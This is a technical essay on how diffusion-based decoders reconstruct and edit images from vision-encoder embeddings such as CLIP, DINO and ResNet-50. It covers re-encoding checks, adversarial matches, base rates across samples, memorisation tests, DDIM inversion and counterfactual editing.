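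Choosing the closest estimate makes the decoder's figures look better, but even the final images were on average much closer to the target than the nearest real photographs were.

Three graduate students judged the pictures less favourably, on a scale from 1 (no main object recognisable) to 4 (acceptably similar to the source photograph). The average for CLIP was about 2.5. For the supervised ResNet-50, the new decoder scored 2.22 on the MS-COCO photographs, compared with 1.86 for RCDM. On ImageNet photographs, both scored 2.40, even though the new decoder matched the embeddings much more closely there too.

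In one case the picture matched CLIP's embedding of a grey fox very closely but showed no recognisable fox. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP has not learned the concept of a grey fox well. Another explanation is that the search found details that make the embeddings match but that people don't notice.

### Why a close match can mislead

An image contains far more numbers than an embedding, and many tiny changes to its pixels can add up to a large change in the embedding. Suppose one number in an embedding is a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values in a 224 × 224 colour image, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1, is practically invisible. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.04. If each change has the same sign as its weight, which the gradient provides, the sum moves by 15.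 Real encoders are more complicated, but they often behave like a weighted sum for small changes.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two unrelated photographs and adjusted the pixels of the first to bring its embedding close to that of the second. With ordinarily trained networks, the embeddings became nearly identical while the first photograph looked almost unchanged. The adjusted photograph would pass a re-encoding check for the second photograph's embedding despite looking nothing like that photograph.

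*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an earlier attack by Sabour and colleagues that also alters an image to match a target's activations inside the network rather than its final output. When they reconstructed a picture from the altered image's activations, it resembled the target. Bordes and colleagues saw something similar when they added a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog so that a classifier on a supervised encoder would label it a lion. From the altered photograph's embedding, RCDM generated a lion. With self-supervised encoders, it generated dogs until the pattern became visible. Their attack takes a single gradient step, so these encoders may still be vulnerable to an attack that takes many.

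Starting from a diffusion model should help, because it favours natural images. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) points out that such deceptive matches rely on noise that is very unlikely in natural images. But strong enough guidance can override this preference. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024), Shen, Jiang and colleagues steered a diffusion model with the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-50, and the classifier's loss became low even in a run that failed to produce the intended bird. To counter this, they average the gradient over several randomly altered copies of the estimated image, because a pattern that depends on exact pixel values is unlikely to work on all of them. Shirahama and colleagues' procedure doesn't include this step.

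*GLIDE* (2021) reports a similar disagreement between a score and human judgement. Steering with CLIP's gradients raised the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, more than classifier-free guidance did. But people preferred the pictures from classifier-free guidance and judged them to match the captions better. The researchers suspected that steering with CLIP had produced adversarial examples for the CLIP model that computed the score.

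The re-encoding check is stronger evidence for RCDM than for a decoder that searches with the encoder's gradients, because RCDM doesn't run the encoder while generating an image and so can't have reached a close match by exploiting it. Ho and Salimans use the same reasoning to argue that classifier-free guidance can't be a gradient attack on a classifier. The search in Shirahama and colleagues' decoder reduces the same distance that the check uses as its score. A distance of 8.6 therefore shows that the search succeeded, but the pictures need a separate test.

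One could also study an encoder whose embeddings are harder to alter with small changes to the image. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on images with small changes chosen to cause as much error as possible. To make one photograph's embedding match another's in these networks, they had to change the first photograph until it looked similar to the second. But this training produces a different encoder, so it doesn't show what an existing one represents.

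### Using a second encoder as a control

A second encoder, g, that played no part in making the picture offers a partial test. The test compares the distance between g(x̂) and g(x), where x is the source photograph, with reference distances from g. If the picture matches in the first encoder but not in the second, it may contain details that only the first responds to. Researchers who try to recover faces from face-recognition systems already do this. *DiffMI* (2025), for example, measures success with recognition models that its search did not use. Shirahama and colleagues mention a held-out encoder only as future work.

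Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) ran a version of this test in *FeatInv*, using 10,000 pictures per encoder. Their decoder draws from the grid of numbers that a network computes just before pooling them into a single vector, and it doesn't use the network's gradients while drawing. For pictures drawn from a ResNet-50's grid, the ResNet-50's top label for the original photograph was among its top five for the picture 87 percent of the time. The figures were 85 percent for ConvNeXt and 87 percent for SwinV2, neither of which had any part in making those pictures.

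All three networks had been trained on ImageNet labels, however, and networks with similar training can share weaknesses. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) measured this problem in face reconstruction, using evaluation models trained on the same data and task as the models the faces were reconstructed from. The evaluation models classified between 74 and 98 percent of the failed reconstructions as the target person, but less than 1 percent of real photographs of other people. The control should therefore differ from the first encoder in its training data and task as well as its architecture. For a supervised ResNet-50, a self-supervised model trained on other photographs would be a better control than another ImageNet classifier.

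A mismatch in the second encoder is harder to interpret. Supervised encoders discard much of the background, so a decoder that works correctly will draw different backgrounds from the same embedding. If the second encoder preserves the background, its embeddings of these pictures will differ greatly from its embedding of the source. It is more informative to test whether the second encoder finds the same main object or property, and to have people look at the pictures.

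### Checking an edited embedding

An edited embedding h′ usually has no source photograph to rank, but one can still draw a picture x̂′ from it and measure the distance between f(x̂′) and h′. That distance should be about as small as it is for the unedited picture, and small compared with the length of the edit. If it is typically larger than the edit, the difference between a single pair of pictures may be mostly decoder error.

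A more direct test measures how much of the edit survives in the pictures. One draws x̂ from h and x̂′ from h′ with the same noise code, encodes both, and computes

s = (f(x̂′) − f(x̂)) · (h′ − h) / ‖h′ − h‖²

where the dot multiplies corresponding numbers and adds up the results. A value of 1 means that the embedding moved the full requested distance along the edit, and 0 means that it didn't move in that direction at all. Suppose h = (1, 2) and h′ = (3, 2), and the pictures have embeddings (1.2, 1.9) and (2.6, 2.4). The requested change is (2, 0) and the actual change is (1.4, 0.5), so s = 2.8 / 4 = 0.7. The pictures show 70 percent of the requested change, plus a change of 0.5 in the second number, which the edit should have left alone. Subtracting one embedding from the other also cancels errors that both pictures share. Repeating the test with several noise codes shows how much the result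 depends on chance.

This test matters because a decoder may ignore part of an edit. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added heavy random noise to the activations of vision networks and then searched for the image whose activations best matched the result. They could still recover the original photograph accurately from the lower and middle layers of VGG19. Many different vectors can thus lead back to the same image. If an edited vector behaves this way, the decoder may draw a clean picture whose embedding is close to h rather than the requested h′.

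Another useful check is to find the real image whose embedding is nearest to h′. If even that image is unusually far away, h′ may be an off-distribution embedding, for which no natural image exists. Neukirch and colleagues averaged the grids of two photographs and found that the cosine similarity between the requested and re-encoded grids was usually lowest for an equal mixture. They conclude that averaging grids in this way may not be a well-defined operation, and they call for a way to detect vectors outside the model's scope.

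Shirahama and colleagues ran a more extreme test by giving their decoder CLIP's embeddings of captions instead of images. The mean squared distance rose from less than 0.1 to 66.3. Part of the problem was that the caption embeddings were about five times as long as those of the photographs. After they shortened the caption embeddings to match, the distance fell to 2.5, still well above the roughly 1.3 between a photograph and its nearest real neighbour. The objects in the captions were barely recognisable in the pictures. The decoder still drew reasonable pictures from image embeddings that were made 20 percent longer or shorter. They conclude that there are no real images near the caption embeddings. A failed search can't prove this, because a better search or diffusion model might find one, but the failure is a good reason not to interpret the pictures.

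Cosine similarity would have been misleading here. It averaged 0.25 between captions and their own photographs but 0.60 between the original caption embeddings and the pictures drawn from them, even though those pictures looked completely different from the photographs.

A second encoder can help check edits too, but it needs a different target, because h′ exists only in the first encoder's space. If the edit is supposed to add glasses, one can use the second encoder to embed real photographs of people with and without glasses, then take the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. The second encoder's embeddings of x̂ and x̂′ should differ in a similar direction. This requires labelled photographs, and the two groups should be as similar as possible apart from the glasses, because people who wear glasses may also differ in other ways, such as age.

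## Reading an unedited embedding from many samples

Before editing an embedding, one needs to know what the decoder generates from it unchanged. A single picture can't show which details come from the embedding, because the decoder fills in whatever the embedding doesn't specify. The usual method is to generate many pictures from the same embedding, each with fresh noise, and compare them. If every picture shows a dog facing left while the background keeps changing, we conclude that the embedding encodes the dog and its pose but not the background. Bordes and colleagues interpret RCDM's pictures this way, as do Ramesh and colleagues with unCLIP's. Counterfactual images require the same comparison, because if the background already varies without an edit, a new background after an edit may have nothing to do with the edit.

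### What an ideal decoder would draw

Let p(x) be the probability of an image x in the decoder's training data. An ideal decoder draws images with the probabilities

p(x | h) = p(x) / P(h) if f(x) = h, and 0 otherwise

where P(h) is the total probability of all images whose embedding is h. The embedding rules out every image that doesn't match it. Among the images that remain, the decoder draws each one in proportion to how common it is in the training data.

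Suppose 100 of the 1,000 training photographs show dogs, and the encoder outputs 1 for a dog and 0 for anything else. Given h = 1, the ideal decoder draws each dog photograph with probability (1/1,000) / (100/1,000) = 1/100. If 90 of the dogs stand on grass, 90 percent of the pictures it draws show grass. The embedding records only that there is a dog, but by the rule it seems to encode grass too.

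With a real encoder, usually only one training image matches an embedding exactly, so the condition f(x) = h is too strict. A trained decoder responds similarly to nearby embeddings, so its images show the information that the embedding encodes coarsely enough for the decoder to use.

### Features that come from the training data

The grass problem is worse with few samples. Bordes and colleagues show seven pictures per embedding in one comparison and three in another. If each picture has a 90 percent chance of showing grass, the chance that all of them show it is 73 percent (0.9³) for three pictures and 48 percent for seven. It takes 29 pictures to bring that chance below 5 percent. If every dog in the training data has a tail, we can't tell from any number of samples whether the embedding encodes tails.

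To judge whether the embedding encodes grass, we can compare the samples with a base rate, the share of the decoder's training images of dogs that show grass. If 90 percent of the samples and 90 percent of the training images show grass, the samples give no evidence that the embedding encodes grass. If the original photograph is unusual, as few as three samples can be enough. Suppose that 2 percent of the training images of dogs show snow, and we decode the embedding of one of those images. If the embedding encoded only "dog", about 2 percent of the samples would show snow, and the probability of three snowy samples in a row would be 8 in a million.

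The base rate has to come from the right group of images. If the dog is a husky and the embedding encodes its breed, the decoder may draw snow because most huskies in its training data stand on snow. The embedding then helps predict the snow without encoding the background separately. One can check this with a photograph of a husky on a beach.

The rule can also fail for features that vary between samples, because the embedding may still carry information about them. For example, an embedding might raise the chance of grass from 50 to 70 percent. The background would still vary, and seven samples would show grass about five times instead of three or four, which is too small a difference to notice. A decoder may also ignore part of the embedding, which is possible in RCDM because it reduces the embedding to 512 numbers. Variation is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has discarded something.

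### Comparing with an untrained encoder

A feature can be present in the embedding without the encoder having learned it. A convolutional network with random weights still averages the responses of many filters, and those averages differ between a mostly blue picture and a mostly green one. To find out what training adds, one can train a separate decoder for an untrained copy of the network and generate samples from its embeddings of the same photographs. If colour stays constant across the samples for both networks, both embeddings encode colour, but the trained network may not have learned to do so.

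Bordes and colleagues made this comparison with a NASA photograph of the Earth, using a ResNet-50 with random weights, a supervised one and one trained with DINO. They emphasise that the supervised embedding doesn't determine the background. A single photograph illustrates the control but can't show what training adds in general.

They also trained separate decoders for one encoder at three stages of its training. The encoder used VICReg, a relative of SimCLR and DINO that keeps the numbers in the embedding varied and uncorrelated. After the encoder's first pass through the data, the decoder turned the embedding of a parrot into images of vehicles in the parrot's colours. After five passes, the shapes were more accurate. So the encoder captured colour and texture almost from the start but needed more training to capture shape.

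Samples also helped explain why one encoder failed. Bordes and colleagues trained a VICReg encoder on images altered only by cropping, without the usual colour changes. A linear probe on its embeddings reached 95 percent accuracy on the training images but only about 20 percent on new ones. When they decoded the embedding of a guitar, the pictures had the guitar's colours but not its shape. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so the encoder could match them without learning about shape.

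### Does training for invariance remove colour and scale?

Most self-supervised methods of this kind alter the colour, size and position of images during training, which might leave the embeddings unaffected by such changes (invariant). Bordes and colleagues tested this by shifting a photograph vertically, zooming in and out, turning it grey and changing its colours. They encoded each altered version and checked whether the decoded pictures changed to match.

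The DINO and SimCLR backbones kept the object's scale, the background's colours, and whether the photograph was grey. A supervised backbone kept these properties too, but its pictures varied much more in other respects. The test partly avoids the base-rate problem because the source changes while the decoder stays the same. Grey photographs are also rare in ImageNet, so a decoder is unlikely to produce several in a row by chance.

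The self-supervised backbones seemed insensitive to vertical shifts. Training may have caused this, but a ResNet-50 also averages over all positions just before it outputs the embedding, which removes much of the information about position regardless of training. An untrained ResNet-50 would be a good control.

The projector, where the training objective applies, generally discarded more information than the backbone. Pictures generated from DINO's projector still reflected the object's scale, but not the background's colour or whether the photograph was grey. SimCLR's projector, however, kept some of the background, and Barlow Twins' projector was similar to its backbone but less sensitive to colour.

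The backbone and projector differed in a similar way on unaltered photographs. Seven samples from a backbone embedding mostly showed the animal in the same pose and at the same size, while samples from a projector embedding varied widely and sometimes showed a different class. This fits with linear probes being more accurate on backbones. Bordes and colleagues found the same difference in DINO when they used photographs unlike those in ImageNet.

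These results come from inspecting a small number of photographs by eye. The large differences, such as grey pictures from one layer and coloured pictures from another, are convincing, but the experiments don't measure how often they occur. The encoders use methods from 2020 and 2021, and nearly all are ResNet-50s. Anyone studying a newer encoder, such as DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, would have to train a decoder for it and repeat the tests.

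### When a classifier makes a mistake

The variety among samples can indicate how certain a classifier is. Bordes and colleagues trained linear classifiers on several self-supervised encoders and selected the ImageNet validation images with the highest and lowest predicted probabilities. The samples for the most confident predictions all belonged to the same class as the source image, while those for the least confident didn't seem to belong to any single class.

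Samples can also help locate the cause of a wrong decision. In the adversarial attack on the dog photograph, RCDM drew a lion from the supervised encoder's embedding, so the error was already in the embedding before it reached the final layer. RCDM kept drawing dogs from the self-supervised encoders' embeddings, and the label stayed the same or changed only to another breed until ε, the amount by which the attack changes every pixel, exceeded 0.5.

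CLIP's label for an image can change even when the pictures generated from its embedding don't. A typographic attack puts a written word on an object to make CLIP classify the object as what the word names. Ramesh and colleagues used a photograph of an apple with the word "iPod" on it. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98 percent and "Granny Smith" 0.02 percent, yet unCLIP usually generated apples from the embedding and never an iPod. With the word "pizza", CLIP still classified the object as an apple, with a probability of 94.33 percent.

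The extreme percentages exaggerate the difference between the two labels. CLIP classifies an image by computing the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and each label's embedding, multiplying the results by a constant (about 100 in OpenAI's released models), and converting them to probabilities. With that constant, odds of 5,000 to 1 require a difference in cosine similarity of only about 0.085. The image's embedding can therefore contain plenty of information about the apple and still be slightly closer to the label "iPod".

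The apples may not have come entirely from the embedding. Ramesh and colleagues describe making variations of a photograph by starting from its noise code and adding fresh noise during sampling. The noise code contains information about the photograph that the embedding lacks, so if they used this method here, the code may have contributed to the apples. Starting from random noise would rule this out. Still, the result shows that a label can be a poor summary of the images a decoder generates from an embedding.

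### Information about parts the encoder did not receive

Some embeddings contain information about things outside the image that the encoder processed. I-JEPA, a self-supervised method from Meta, trains a model to produce such embeddings. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) describes two networks. The first encodes the visible part of a photograph. The second, the predictor, takes that encoding and the position of a hidden block, and predicts the embeddings of the patches in the block. Training usually uses four such blocks, each covering 15 to 20 percent of the image.

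To find out what the predictor had learned, the researchers froze both networks, averaged the predictor's outputs over the block, and trained an RCDM decoder on the averages. The samples all showed the same hidden part in the same pose, for example the back of a bird or the top of a car. The background and fine detail varied, and the researchers took this as evidence that the predictor discards them. But averaging can also remove detail. A dark patch and a light patch in the predicted block may have the same average as two grey patches. Decoding the patches separately would show whether the detail was missing before the averaging.

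The same study decoded averaged embeddings of whole images from I-JEPA's encoder and compared the samples with those from MSN, an earlier method that trains for invariance to altered and partly hidden images. I-JEPA's samples kept the objects and their poses, while MSN's varied in pose, scale and number of objects. One would expect this difference from the two kinds of training, though the networks also differed in size and patch size.

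By memorising its training images, an encoder can also unintentionally acquire information about objects absent from its input. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) starts with a crop of a training photograph that contains only water. Pictures generated from a self-supervised encoder's embedding of the crop showed a black swan, the bird in the rest of the photograph. For a photograph outside the training set, the pictures suggested a waterbird, but the wrong kind.

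A base rate could in principle explain the swan. If black swans were the only animals on water in the training data, any encoder trained on those data could associate water with them. Meehan and colleagues therefore trained two encoders on separate sets of images, A and B, and gave both background crops from A. If both encoders make the same association, it probably reflects a general pattern in the data. If only the encoder trained on A makes it, that encoder has probably memorised the photograph.

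They measured this as follows:

1. Take the largest crop of a photograph that doesn't overlap the box marking the object.
2. Encode the crop, and find the 100 nearest embeddings in a third set of labelled images that neither encoder trained on.
3. Use the most common label among those images as the guess at the missing object.
4. Repeat the test with the other encoder and compare the guesses.

With VICReg, for more than 15 percent of the photographs, the guess was right with the encoder that had trained on the photograph and wrong with the other encoder. The reverse was true for fewer than 5 percent, which must be due to chance because the other encoder had never trained on them. Subtracting the second figure from the first, Meehan and colleagues conclude that VICReg had memorised at least 10 percent of its training images in this sense. For the 1 percent of photographs on which the nearest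 images agreed most strongly, the guesses were right nearly 95 percent of the time.

The encoders also differed in which images they placed near a crop. For a patch of water from a photograph of a dam, the nearest images were other dams for the encoder that had trained on the photograph, and things such as sea turtles and submarines for the other encoder. Some associations were more specific than ImageNet's labels. ImageNet has one class for badgers, but crops from photographs of European badgers were near images of European badgers, and crops from photographs of American badgers were near images of American ones. The researchers picked these examples by hand from the most confident cases, so the examples show that such memorisation occurs but not how common it is.

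The swan pictures are a less direct reading of an embedding than RCDM's usual samples. Meehan and colleagues found the five nearest neighbours of the crop's embedding in the third set, averaged the backbone embeddings of those images, and decoded the average rather than the crop's own embedding. The swan's appearance therefore comes from other photographs, and the crop's embedding only determined which ones. That is enough to reveal what kind of object was missing, but a close resemblance to the original photograph doesn't mean the embedding contained all the visible detail.

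VICReg's memorisation was strongest in the projector and almost absent in the backbone. The same training pressure could cause both this and RCDM's finding that projectors discard more information than backbones. To give two crops of one photograph similar embeddings, the projector has to discard what differs between them, and it can also learn that this particular water belongs with this particular swan. In SimCLR, the backbone and projector memorised to a similar degree.

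Memorisation grew with longer training. For VICReg, Meehan and colleagues compared the two encoders' accuracy on the 20 percent of photographs where each was most confident. The gap rose from under 10 percentage points after 250 passes through the data to over 30 after 1,000. The usual test for overfitting, which compares a linear probe's accuracy on training and new images, did not detect the increase. Photographs that the encoder did not train on are therefore safer for reading an embedding, and Bordes and colleagues used such photographs in most of their experiments.

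### How much detail an embedding contains

One can also remove detail from an embedding in stages and see what disappears from the picture. Ramesh and colleagues did this to CLIP embeddings with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the embeddings vary along them from image to image. They rebuilt each embedding from its first 20 directions, then from 30, 40 and so on up to 320, and decoded each version with the same noise. For a picture of food, the first directions gave the general type of scene, with food and perhaps a container, and later ones made the objects specific, adding tomatoes and a bottle. About 319 of the 1,024 directions were enough to rebuild the embeddings with an average error below 1 percent.

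The general order, from type of object to exact shape, is plausible, but the pictures from the shortest versions are harder to interpret because, with only 20 directions, most of the picture has to come from the decoder's training data. The decoder might draw a container because food is often in one, even if those 20 directions contain nothing about containers. Comparing several samples at each stage with base rates would show whether such details come from the embedding or the training data.

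Calvo-González and Fleuret applied the same analysis to DINOv2's patch tokens and to the pixels of small image patches. It took 21 of 588 directions to account for 95 percent of the variation in the pixels, and 594 of 768 to do so for the tokens. They infer that the numbers within a token contain little repetition. Discarding many of those numbers would therefore lose a good deal of the variation, though the analysis doesn't show what they represent.

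Decoders turn much of this content back into recognisable photographs, but the quality depends on the decoder as well as the tokens. Ghosh and colleagues gave the same kind of DINOv2 tokens to two generators. The one that works on compressed images reached the 16.86 decibels mentioned earlier, a typical error of about 14 percent of the range from black to white. The one that works directly on pixels reached 14.33 decibels, an error of about 19 percent. They scored 0.48 and 0.44 respectively on SSIM, which measures similarity in local structure and is 1 for identical images. Since the tokens were the same, the second generator must have missed information that the first could use. A reconstruction therefore sets a lower limit on what the tokens contain, and a better decoder might recover more.

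DINOv2's training also includes changes of colour. According to Calvo-González and Fleuret, many had therefore considered it impractical to decode such features into pixels, until the representation autoencoder produced accurate reconstructions. These reconstructions agree with RCDM's finding that earlier backbones keep colour. However, a decoder can also infer many colours from the objects, such as yellow for a banana, and the colour errors on unfamiliar images suggest that it sometimes does. Decoding a photograph of a blue banana would test whether the colour comes from the tokens.

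A similar test could show how much layout DINOv2's CLS token retains compared with its patch tokens. One would train the same type of decoder on each and use photographs with the main object near a corner. Photographers usually centre the main object, so a centred object in every sample would be weak evidence that the embedding encodes position. If the samples from the patch tokens put the object in the correct corner and those from the CLS token did not, this would be good evidence that the CLS token does not specify the object's position.

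## Keeping the rest of the image fixed

Suppose a picture generated from h shows a dog on grass, and one generated from the edited h′ shows a dog in clothes on sand. The sand may come from the edit or from the random noise used to generate the second picture, and we can't tell which from two independent samples.

### Sharing noise and averaging over it

The simplest remedy is to generate both pictures from the same noise, so that any difference between them comes from the edit. With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, this means starting both from the same noise code x_T. Other samplers add fresh noise at every step, so the two runs must also share that noise, which they do if the random-number generator starts from the same seed.

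That difference may still be specific to one noise code. If a noise code produces a background close to the boundary between grass and sand, almost any change to h could switch it, even one unrelated to backgrounds. It is safer to repeat the comparison with many noise codes and see which changes recur.

For a numerical result, one can measure a property of every picture, such as the brightness b of the background, and average the differences within pairs. Sharing noise makes this average more precise, because the variance of a difference is

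Var(b′ − b) = Var(b′) + Var(b) − 2 · Cov(b′, b)

If brightness has a standard deviation of 10 both before and after the edit, the difference in brightness between unrelated pictures has a variance of 100 + 100 = 200. If shared noise produces a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 200 − 180 = 20, so a tenth as many pairs are needed for the same precision. Averaging pixels works less well, because glasses in slightly different places blur together.

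These pictures are all generated, which is enough for studying what an edit means. Showing the edit's effect on a particular photograph also requires the noise code from which the decoder would reconstruct that photograph.

### DDIM inversion

At each step, a DDIM sampler takes the network's guess at the noise, ε̂, and the estimate of the clean image that follows from it, x̂. It then mixes the two again in the proportions of the next, less noisy level:

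x_(t−1) = √ᾱ_(t−1) · x̂ + √(1 − ᾱ_(t−1)) · ε̂

The pixel from the background section has the value 1.0 at ᾱ_t = 0.64, with a noise guess of 0.8 and a clean estimate of 0.65. If the next level has ᾱ = 0.81, the pixel's new value is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.436 × 0.8 = 0.934.

DDIM inversion uses the same recipe with the proportions of the next noisier level:

x_(t+1) = √ᾱ_(t+1) · x̂ + √(1 − ᾱ_(t+1)) · ε̂

Repeating this step from the photograph up to level T gives the noise code. The process is deterministic, and running the sampler from this code should return the photograph.

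The match is only approximate. The sampler steps from x_(t+1) to x_t using the network's guess made at x_(t+1), but inversion has to use the guess made at x_t because x_(t+1) is not yet known. If the network also guesses 0.8 for the pixel at 0.934, the inverted step returns exactly 1.0, but if it guesses 0.7, the step returns 0.979. Inversion improves with more steps because the levels are closer together, so the guesses at neighbouring levels differ less.

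To edit a photograph this way:

1. Encode the photograph x to get h.
2. Invert x, with h as the decoder's condition, to get x_T.
3. Decode x_T with h and check that the photograph comes back.
4. Change h to h′ and decode x_T with h′.

As with other edits, the pictures to compare are the two decoded ones, here from steps 3 and 4.

### The diffusion autoencoder

In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) combined this kind of inversion with their own encoder. Their system describes an image with two codes. A convolutional network computes a semantic code of 512 numbers. DDIM inversion, conditioned on the semantic code, then computes a noise code the size of the image, which is 49,152 numbers for a 128 × 128 pixel colour image. The semantic code enters the decoder through the multiplying normalisation layers that DiDAE later used.

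To find out what each code contains, they kept a face's semantic code and drew new noise codes at random. Only minor details changed, such as strands of hair, skin texture, and the eyes or mouth. Changing the semantic code produced different people, with different face shapes and lighting. They also trained an ordinary DDIM model, which has no semantic code, and blended the noise codes of two photographs. The resulting images kept the overall composition and background colours but resembled neither person.

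The researchers trained the models on one collection of portraits, then measured how accurately they reconstructed 30,000 photographs from another, CelebA-HQ, in 100 diffusion steps. LPIPS compares images using the features of a trained network. Identical images score 0 on LPIPS and 1 on SSIM.

| Input to the decoder | SSIM | LPIPS | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic code, random noise | 0.677 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
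| Noise code only (ordinary DDIM) | 0.917 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| Both codes | 0.991 | 0.011 | 0.00006 |

The semantic code alone gives a face that resembles the original but doesn't match it pixel by pixel, and the noise code supplies the remaining detail. The semantic code also seems to make inversion more accurate. With both codes, 20 steps gave an SSIM of 0.927, slightly better than the ordinary model's result after 100 steps.

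When Preechakul and colleagues changed the semantic code to add a smile and kept the noise code, the person's hair and background stayed almost the same, as they should in an embedding edit. But they trained the encoder together with the decoder, so the edit shows only what that encoder's code represents, not what the embeddings of CLIP or any other existing model represent. To study an existing model, one has to replace the learned encoder with that model's frozen encoder.

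DDIM inversion still works after this replacement, but the two codes may divide the image differently. If a supervised encoder discards the background, the noise code must contain it as well as fine details such as strands of hair. A good reconstruction doesn't show which code holds what. Preechakul and colleagues found that their system could reconstruct images unlike its training data because the noise code is large, even though the resulting codes could be too unusual to interpret or interpolate.

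### Too much or too little in the noise code

The noise code x_T can contain traces of the property being edited. If it encodes part of a smile, the decoder may still produce some of that smile even when the edited embedding specifies a neutral face. Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024) describe such remnants in both diffusion models and hierarchical autoencoders in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*. Using random noise instead avoids the remnants, but it also loses the details that the embedding omits, so the person's identity drifts.

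Researchers who generate counterfactual images in the causal sense have studied this trade-off most closely. They use a structural causal model, which computes each variable from its causes and a noise term. An image is x = f(u, a), where a lists attributes such as "smiling" and u covers everything else. Judea Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals then has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer u from the photograph and its attributes.
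2. Action: set an attribute to a new value and update any attributes it causes, to get a′.
3. Prediction: compute the new image from the old u and the new attributes.

The counterfactual image is x′ = f(f⁻¹(x, a), a′). With a diffusion model, DDIM inversion performs the abduction (f⁻¹) and the ordinary sampler performs the prediction (f). An embedding edit has the same form, with h in place of a, but the encoder computes h from the image, so h is not a cause of the image. Also, no causal graph specifies what else should change when one part of h changes.

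Three tests used with this procedure also apply to embedding edits. Composition measures how much an image changes when one inverts and decodes it without an edit. Effectiveness measures whether the intended change appears, usually according to a separate classifier. Reversibility measures how closely one can recover the original image by making the edit, inverting the result under the new condition, and decoding it with the old one.

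No single test is enough, because a method that ignores every edit gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) tested Diff-SCM, an earlier diffusion method, on handwritten digits and saw nearly this result. Diff-SCM had the lowest reversibility error of the methods they compared, but after an edit to a random new digit, a classifier recognised the requested digit only 17 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent if every digit were left unchanged.

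### CausalDiffAE

In *Causal Diffusion Autoencoders*, Komanduri, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built the causal graph into the semantic code. Their encoder produces one noise term for each attribute, and small networks compute each attribute from its noise term and its causes. Labels in the training data tie each entry of the code to a named attribute. The researchers choose the graph in advance. For example, they specify that thicker digits are brighter, or that a pendulum's angle and the position of a light determine the shadow.

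CausalDiffAE scored 0.993 for digits, compared with 0.358 for the original diffusion autoencoder, on a measure that reaches 1 when each number in the code corresponds to a single attribute. The labels account for at least part of this gap, since the original had none. A version that received labels but no causal graph is a fairer comparison. After an edit to thickness, the average error in brightness was 0.503 for CausalDiffAE and 0.794 for that version, so the graph made the edit's effect on brightness more accurate. The errors in thickness itself were almost equal (0.392 and 0.377).

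These measurements cover the attributes and don't show how well the rest of the image is preserved. The published algorithm obtains x_T by adding random noise to the original image, without DDIM inversion. At the final noise level, x_T retains almost nothing of the image, so most details that the attributes don't cover would be random.

### Semantic abduction

Rasal and colleagues' method gives the decoder the labelled attributes and a learned semantic code, and finds the noise code by inversion. They compared it with a version without the semantic code. The results below are for edits that change the digit in an image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the errors are multiplied by 100. A guidance strength of 1 means no guidance.

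| Codes, besides the attributes | Guidance | Requested digit recognised | Composition error | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 96.3% | 0.555 | 3.78 |
| Noise | 3 | 99.9% | 3.29 | 5.70 |
| Noise and semantic | 1 | 83.0% | 0.139 | 5.60 |
| Noise and semantic | 3 | 99.8% | 2.17 | 5.35 |

Without guidance, the semantic code cut the composition error by three quarters, but more edits failed, presumably because the code contained information about the old digit, which made the new one harder to draw. Guidance largely fixed the failed edits but made reconstruction much worse.

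The semantic code gave a better trade-off between preserving the image and making the edit on faces from CelebA-HQ. For edits that added or removed glasses without guidance, it reduced the LPIPS difference between the images before and after the edit from 0.119 to 0.077. The F1 score for glasses, on which 100 is perfect, fell only from 94.1 to 93.3. Part of the LPIPS difference comes from the glasses themselves, so the best possible value is above 0.

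Early experiments with faces also produced entangled edits, where changing a smile sometimes removed hair or glasses. To prevent this, Rasal and colleagues gave the decoder four more attributes (male, lipstick, bald and hat) and held them fixed. The same approach removed about 95 percent of triangular skin markers and 92 percent of circular ones from mammograms, but it requires labels for the properties to hold fixed or remove.

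### How guidance disturbs inversion

Classifier-free guidance makes inversion inexact because inversion usually uses the ordinary noise estimate made with h, while decoding uses the guided one. The sampler therefore leaves the path that inversion took, even if nobody edits the embedding. In the face experiment, guidance at strength 2 raised the composition error from 0.007 to 0.130 with both codes. RCDM doesn't have this problem, since it uses no guidance.

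Mokady and colleagues had observed poor reconstructions of this kind with Stable Diffusion and corrected them by adjusting the blank condition, ∅, separately at each step. Rasal and colleagues use a cheaper version:

∅_t ← ∅_t − η · ∇‖x_(t−1) − x̃_(t−1)‖²

Here x_(t−1) is the image on the inversion path, x̃_(t−1) is the image that guided sampling produces with the original condition, and η is the step size. The update changes ∅_t so that guided sampling stays closer to the inversion path. Sampling for the edited image then uses the same adjusted ∅_t. In their examples, this preserved hairstyles, skin tone and backgrounds better, although they tuned η separately for each face shown.

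How often training uses the blank condition also matters. With noise codes alone and guidance at 3, using the blank in half of the training examples instead of a tenth reduced the composition error for digits from 3.29 to 1.71. It also reduced the share of edited digits that the classifier recognised from 99.9 to 97.6 percent.

### Guiding only the edited attribute

Guidance also strengthens attributes that nobody meant to change. If the condition specifies "smiling, male, young" and the edit concerns only the smile, ordinary guidance exaggerates all three. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, give each group of attributes its own strength:

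ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + Σ_m ω_m · (ε_θ(x_t, t, a^(m)) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅))

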